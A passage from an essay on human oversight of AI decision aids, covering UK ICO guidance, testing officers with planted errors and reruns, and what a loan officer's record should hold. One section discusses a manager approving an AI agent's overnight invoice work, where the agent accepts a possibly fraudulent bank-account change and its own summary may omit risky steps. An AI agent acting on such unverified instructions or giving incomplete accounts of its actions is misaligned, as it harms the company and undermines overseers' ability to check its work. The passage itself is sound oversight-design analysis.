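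Another chapter, the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, lists five things that should shape an explanation: the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. It is mostly about the people a decision affects. For staff who use a model's output, it recommends explanations with enough depth to help them reason from the evidence, with the context and the model's limitations in mind. This advice is sensible but too vague for a bank to use in deciding what to put on the officer's screen.

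A rough calculation makes it more definite. Checking a recommendation is worth the trouble if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake in time, L is the harm the mistake would otherwise do, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the loan aid is wrong about 5% of applicants, spending ten minutes on the explanation would reveal half of those mistakes in time, and each mistake costs the bank and the applicant £2,000 between them. Reading the explanation then saves an average of £50 per applicant, which is probably several times what the officer's time costs. If the explanation never reveals a mistake, r is zero and reading it isn't worthwhile, however large L is.

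The harm L depends on whether someone can reverse the decision before the damage is done. Frances Walter won her case, but only after she had spent her life savings. The man with the missed payment can apply again next month, but that won't help him if he wanted the loan for a house and someone else has bought it by then.

Time affects both c and r. An owner with two minutes can't follow a long path, so her organisation has to test the aid on similar cases beforehand and give her a simple rule for when to ignore it. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, however much information the software provides.

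The number of cases has a similar effect. An officer with 12 files in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each, while an officer with 240 has two minutes. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, describes a hiring manager trained to review every candidate's score. The manager concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button, the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

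On the calculation above, a busy bank might check only a sample of its refusals. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement, because some people's cases would go unchecked. The bank may still check only a sample, but it must then treat the unchecked refusals as automated and give those applicants the legal safeguards for automated decisions. This seems right, because an average saving doesn't explain to an applicant why the bank refused him.

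The owner's expertise mainly affects r. An officer who remembers the payment system failing needs only the date of the missed payment, while a new colleague also needs a link to the fault log. Experts in a field may still know little about the aid. A radiologist with thirty years' experience can't tell from an image whether the system performs badly on scans from a particular machine.

The kind of evidence determines what the decision owner can check. She can recalculate a number, or change it and rerun the aid. She can read a passage of text in its source, if the screen takes her to the right page. She can look at an image, but she can't easily remove a shadow from it and get a realistic picture to run again. The ICO instead distinguishes facts a person can change, such as spending, from fixed ones, such as genes, and thinks patients are less likely to dispute a result based on fixed facts.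 The owner should check those results just as carefully, because a laboratory can still mix up two samples.

### Three owners

| | Loan officer | Radiologist in breast screening | Manager approving an AI agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | A lost loan or an unpaid debt | A missed cancer or a needless recall | Anything the agent has permission to do |
| Can someone reverse it? | Often, if the applicant finds out in time | A recall, yes; a missed cancer may grow until the next screening | Some steps, but not a sent e-mail or a payment to a fraudster |
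| Time and volume | Several minutes per file | Less time and more cases | One approval for hundreds of steps |
| What she knows | The applicant and the bank's systems | How cancers look | The goal, but perhaps not the technical steps |
| Evidence | Numbers and records | Images | Text, code and the results of other software |
| What she most needs | Pivotal conditions and a way to rerun the aid | The place to look, and the cases the system handles badly | Assumptions and irreversible actions, before they take effect |

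The radiologist, who can examine the evidence directly, needs the least explanation of the three, and the loan officer needs more.

The manager has the hardest job because she must approve the work of an AI agent, which carries out a task by itself using other software. Suppose the agent works overnight on 300 invoices, takes 600 steps, and leaves 280 payments for her to approve. Checking each step for 20 seconds would take her three hours and 20 minutes. But she can't ignore the steps, because even if the agent gets 999 in 1,000 right and its mistakes are independent, there is a 45% chance of at least one mistake in the 600.

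She mainly needs to see the few risky steps. One supplier's e-mail announced a new bank account, and the agent assumed the message was genuine. If it wasn't, the company will pay a fraudster. A summary such as "280 payments matched and ready" omits this assumption, which the screen should show at the top. The list of actions should come from the software's log, because the agent's summary is a written rationale and may leave out something important.

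Approval at the end comes too late for anything the agent has already done, such as e-mailing forty suppliers. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent could do with personal data. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the ICO thinks oversight requires more than reviewing results afterwards. Organisations should know the system's objectives, the data it can reach, the actions it may take and the stages at which a person can intervene. Tight permissions also leave the manager with less to review, because she doesn't have to check for errors in changes the agent can't make, such as changes to a supplier's bank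 details.

These expectations may change. The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November 2026, and *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post by an ICO director, promises guidance in spring 2027.

### Testing whether she can use the explanation

The most direct test is to plant errors. The bank takes 200 closed files and puts a mistake that changes the aid's recommendation into 20 of them, such as a payment the bank lost or a repaid loan that still counts as debt. Officers decide all 200 at their normal speed. The bank counts how many of the 20 bad recommendations they catch and how many good ones they reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20. If another group of officers decides the same files without explanations, the bank can compare the two groups to measure how the explanations affect the results.

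The test covers only errors that somebody thought of planting, so it would miss a harmful pattern in the aid that nobody at the bank suspects. Officers who know about the test may also look harder than usual, especially if one file in ten contains a mistake, far more than they normally see. The bank could mix the files into ordinary work instead, but then someone has to make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant. The results are also imprecise when few errors are planted. If an officer catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

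Another test is to ask her to predict what the aid will recommend. She sees a file with the aid's recommendation and explanation, and then a changed copy, such as the man's file without the missed payment. She predicts the recommendation for the copy, and the bank runs the aid on it to check her answer. About half the changes should alter the recommendation, or she could do well by always answering "no change". She would also need a high score, because by guessing she has a 25% chance of getting at least 12 of 20 right, but only a 2% chance of getting at least 15.

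An officer could pass this test and still be a poor safeguard, because she may predict the aid's output perfectly and agree with all its mistakes. The test also works poorly for images. A hospital could use pairs of similar real scans, although the scans in each pair will differ in more than one way.

The bank should test the explanation itself by changing a condition the explanation names as pivotal and rerunning the aid, as when measuring the pivotal flip rate. It should also change facts the explanation doesn't mention. Under rule A, a screen that names only the debt ratio passes the first test, and only rerunning the aid without the missed payment reveals that the missed payment was also pivotal.

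Reruns also have limits. To detect a rule like B, the tester must also try pairs of facts, and a file with 20 facts has 190 pairs. The tester can't learn from a rerun whether the officer read the explanation or whether the record is true. Rerunning an agent also requires a copy of the systems it acts on, because otherwise the test might pay the suppliers twice.

Finally, the bank can ask the officer to give her reasons to someone playing the applicant. That person then says what he would dispute and what he would do to qualify next time, and a colleague who knows the results of the reruns marks his answers. The colleague can use a list from the ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The draft is about solely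 automated decisions, but an applicant would want the same information from an officer.

An articulate officer may do well on this test by giving a plausible justification without knowing what produced the recommendation. The bank can make this harder by including two files that the aid refused for different reasons and checking whether her explanations differ accordingly.

If the bank can run only one test of its officers, it should plant errors, because an officer could pass the prediction and reason-giving tests without catching any mistakes. Reruns require few enough resources to do regularly in any case.

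### Checklists and experiments

A regulator might not ask for any of this. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers measured whether they noticed wrong outputs and overrode them.

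A bank could pass the checklist by giving its officers a day's training and an override button, even if none of them could tell rule A from rule B. Langer and colleagues share this worry. They also doubt that a checklist could be complete, because an inspector can always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

The objection to experiments is mostly cost, since an organisation needs people trained in psychology or a related field. Results from one setting also may not apply in another, and it is unclear whether to repeat the experiments when the system is updated or the staff change. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. Testing whether people notice planted errors of fact avoids this difficulty, but it can't detect unfairness.

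Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This seems too weak for decisions that can do serious harm, because an owner who never catches an error can still clearly pass a checklist. It would be better to choose the method for each question. An inspector can see whether the screen has a rerun button, but finding out whether officers know when to use it requires a test.

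The test need not be large. In a day, thirty officers could each decide a small set of files containing the same 20 planted errors, giving the bank 600 results. These would show fairly precisely how well the bank's officers catch those errors, but not how well they catch others, so the next round should use new ones. The bank should also set the pass mark in advance. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could defend whatever they did as the best possible option.

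### What to record

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part, but doesn't specify what the record should contain. The loan officer's record should cover the version of the aid, the evidence available to her, what she saw, and what she accepted or rejected and why.

An update can change the rule a system applies, so a record that omits the version may not explain the recommendation. The ICO's *Documentation*, part of its guidance on explaining AI, asks organisations to track every update so they can account for differences between versions. They should also document how staff see the result, including error rates and measures of uncertainty. A saved copy of the officer's screen records this better than a description, because the bank may have redesigned the screen by the time anyone asks.

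The evidence available to the person who owns the decision includes documents she could have opened but didn't. She is partly to blame for missing the bank's mistake if the fault log was one click away, but the bank is to blame if she had no access to the log.

She should accept or reject each claim separately. If she only writes "disagreed with the aid", a reader can't tell that she accepted the debt ratio and rejected only the missed payment. She also has to write the reasons herself, before she knows how the loan turns out, even when she agrees with the aid. Software can fill in the rest, so she only has to write a few sentences.

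Across many files, these records help the bank find faults in the aid. The ICO's draft on safeguards notes that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system itself may need attention.

Both drafts date from 31 March 2026. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer and the statutory code in 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

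### Evidence that the supplier holds

A bank that buys its decision aid may be unable to complete such a record. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Ana Jankov, November 2026) argues that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The bank, the software company, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each have part of it. The bank's logs often contain the AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds.

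Without the threshold, the loan officer may be unable to tell rule A from rule B, because in an aid that adds up points, the threshold may be the only difference between them. A log containing only the man's file and the word "refuse" is consistent with both rules. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models, so a system that the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

The ICO's chapter on organisational roles makes the buyer mainly responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. It adds that the supplier should train the staff who use the system, and that a system with no built-in explanations may need a second model to explain it. That would usually mean relying on post-hoc explanations, with all their limits.

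The bank has the most influence before it signs the contract. The ICO's *Contracts and third parties*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends asking for documents on how the supplier trained the model and chose its features, reports on how well people can interpret its decisions, and evidence of user testing. It also recommends clauses that allow audits. For the loan aid, the bank should also demand a version number with every recommendation, notice before any change, and the ability to rerun an old version for as long as an applicant can complain. A small bank may not be able to get all this from a large supplier. If it can't, it should consider whether to use the aid for refusals at all.

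The lender can detect some changes without the supplier's help by running the same set of test files through the aid every month. One file should have a high debt ratio and no missed payments. If the aid approves that file in November and refuses it in December, something like a switch from rule A to rule B has occurred, regardless of what the supplier wrote in the release notes.

### The loan officer's record

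Under rule A, the officer's record of the man's application might read as follows, with invented dates and amounts.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Aid | Version 4.2. Refuses if the debt ratio is above 40% and there is a missed payment. Monthly test files gave the expected results on 1 December 2026. |
| Evidence available | Application, payslips, account statements, repayment record, fault log of the payment system, lending policy. |
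| View before seeing the recommendation (3 December, 10:04) | Steady job, high debts. The missed payment of 14 September may be the bank's fault. Inclined to lend if so. |
| What the screen showed (10:09) | "Refuse. Debt ratio 52%, limit 40%. One missed payment, 14 September. Without either one, the aid would recommend approval. The aid does not know why a payment was missed." Copy of screen saved. |
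| Checks | Repayments of £1,560 on an income of £3,000 a month make 52%. The fault log shows that the payment system failed on 14 September. His statement shows enough money in the account that day. |
| Rerun (10:21) | Same version, missed payment removed, nothing else changed. Result: approve. |
| Accepted | The debt ratio, and the second recommendation. |
| Rejected | The missed payment, because the bank caused it, and the first recommendation, because it depended on that payment. |
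| Decision and reasons | Approve. The lending policy allows a ratio above 40% when the applicant has no missed payments, and his payslips show steady income. |
| What the applicant heard | The bank has approved the loan. It had wrongly recorded a missed payment and is correcting this. His debts are above the usual limit, so a real missed payment could lead to a refusal next time. |
| Still unknown | Whether he will repay. |
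| Passed on | Asked the payments team to correct the ledger and to list every other customer whose payment failed on 14 September. |
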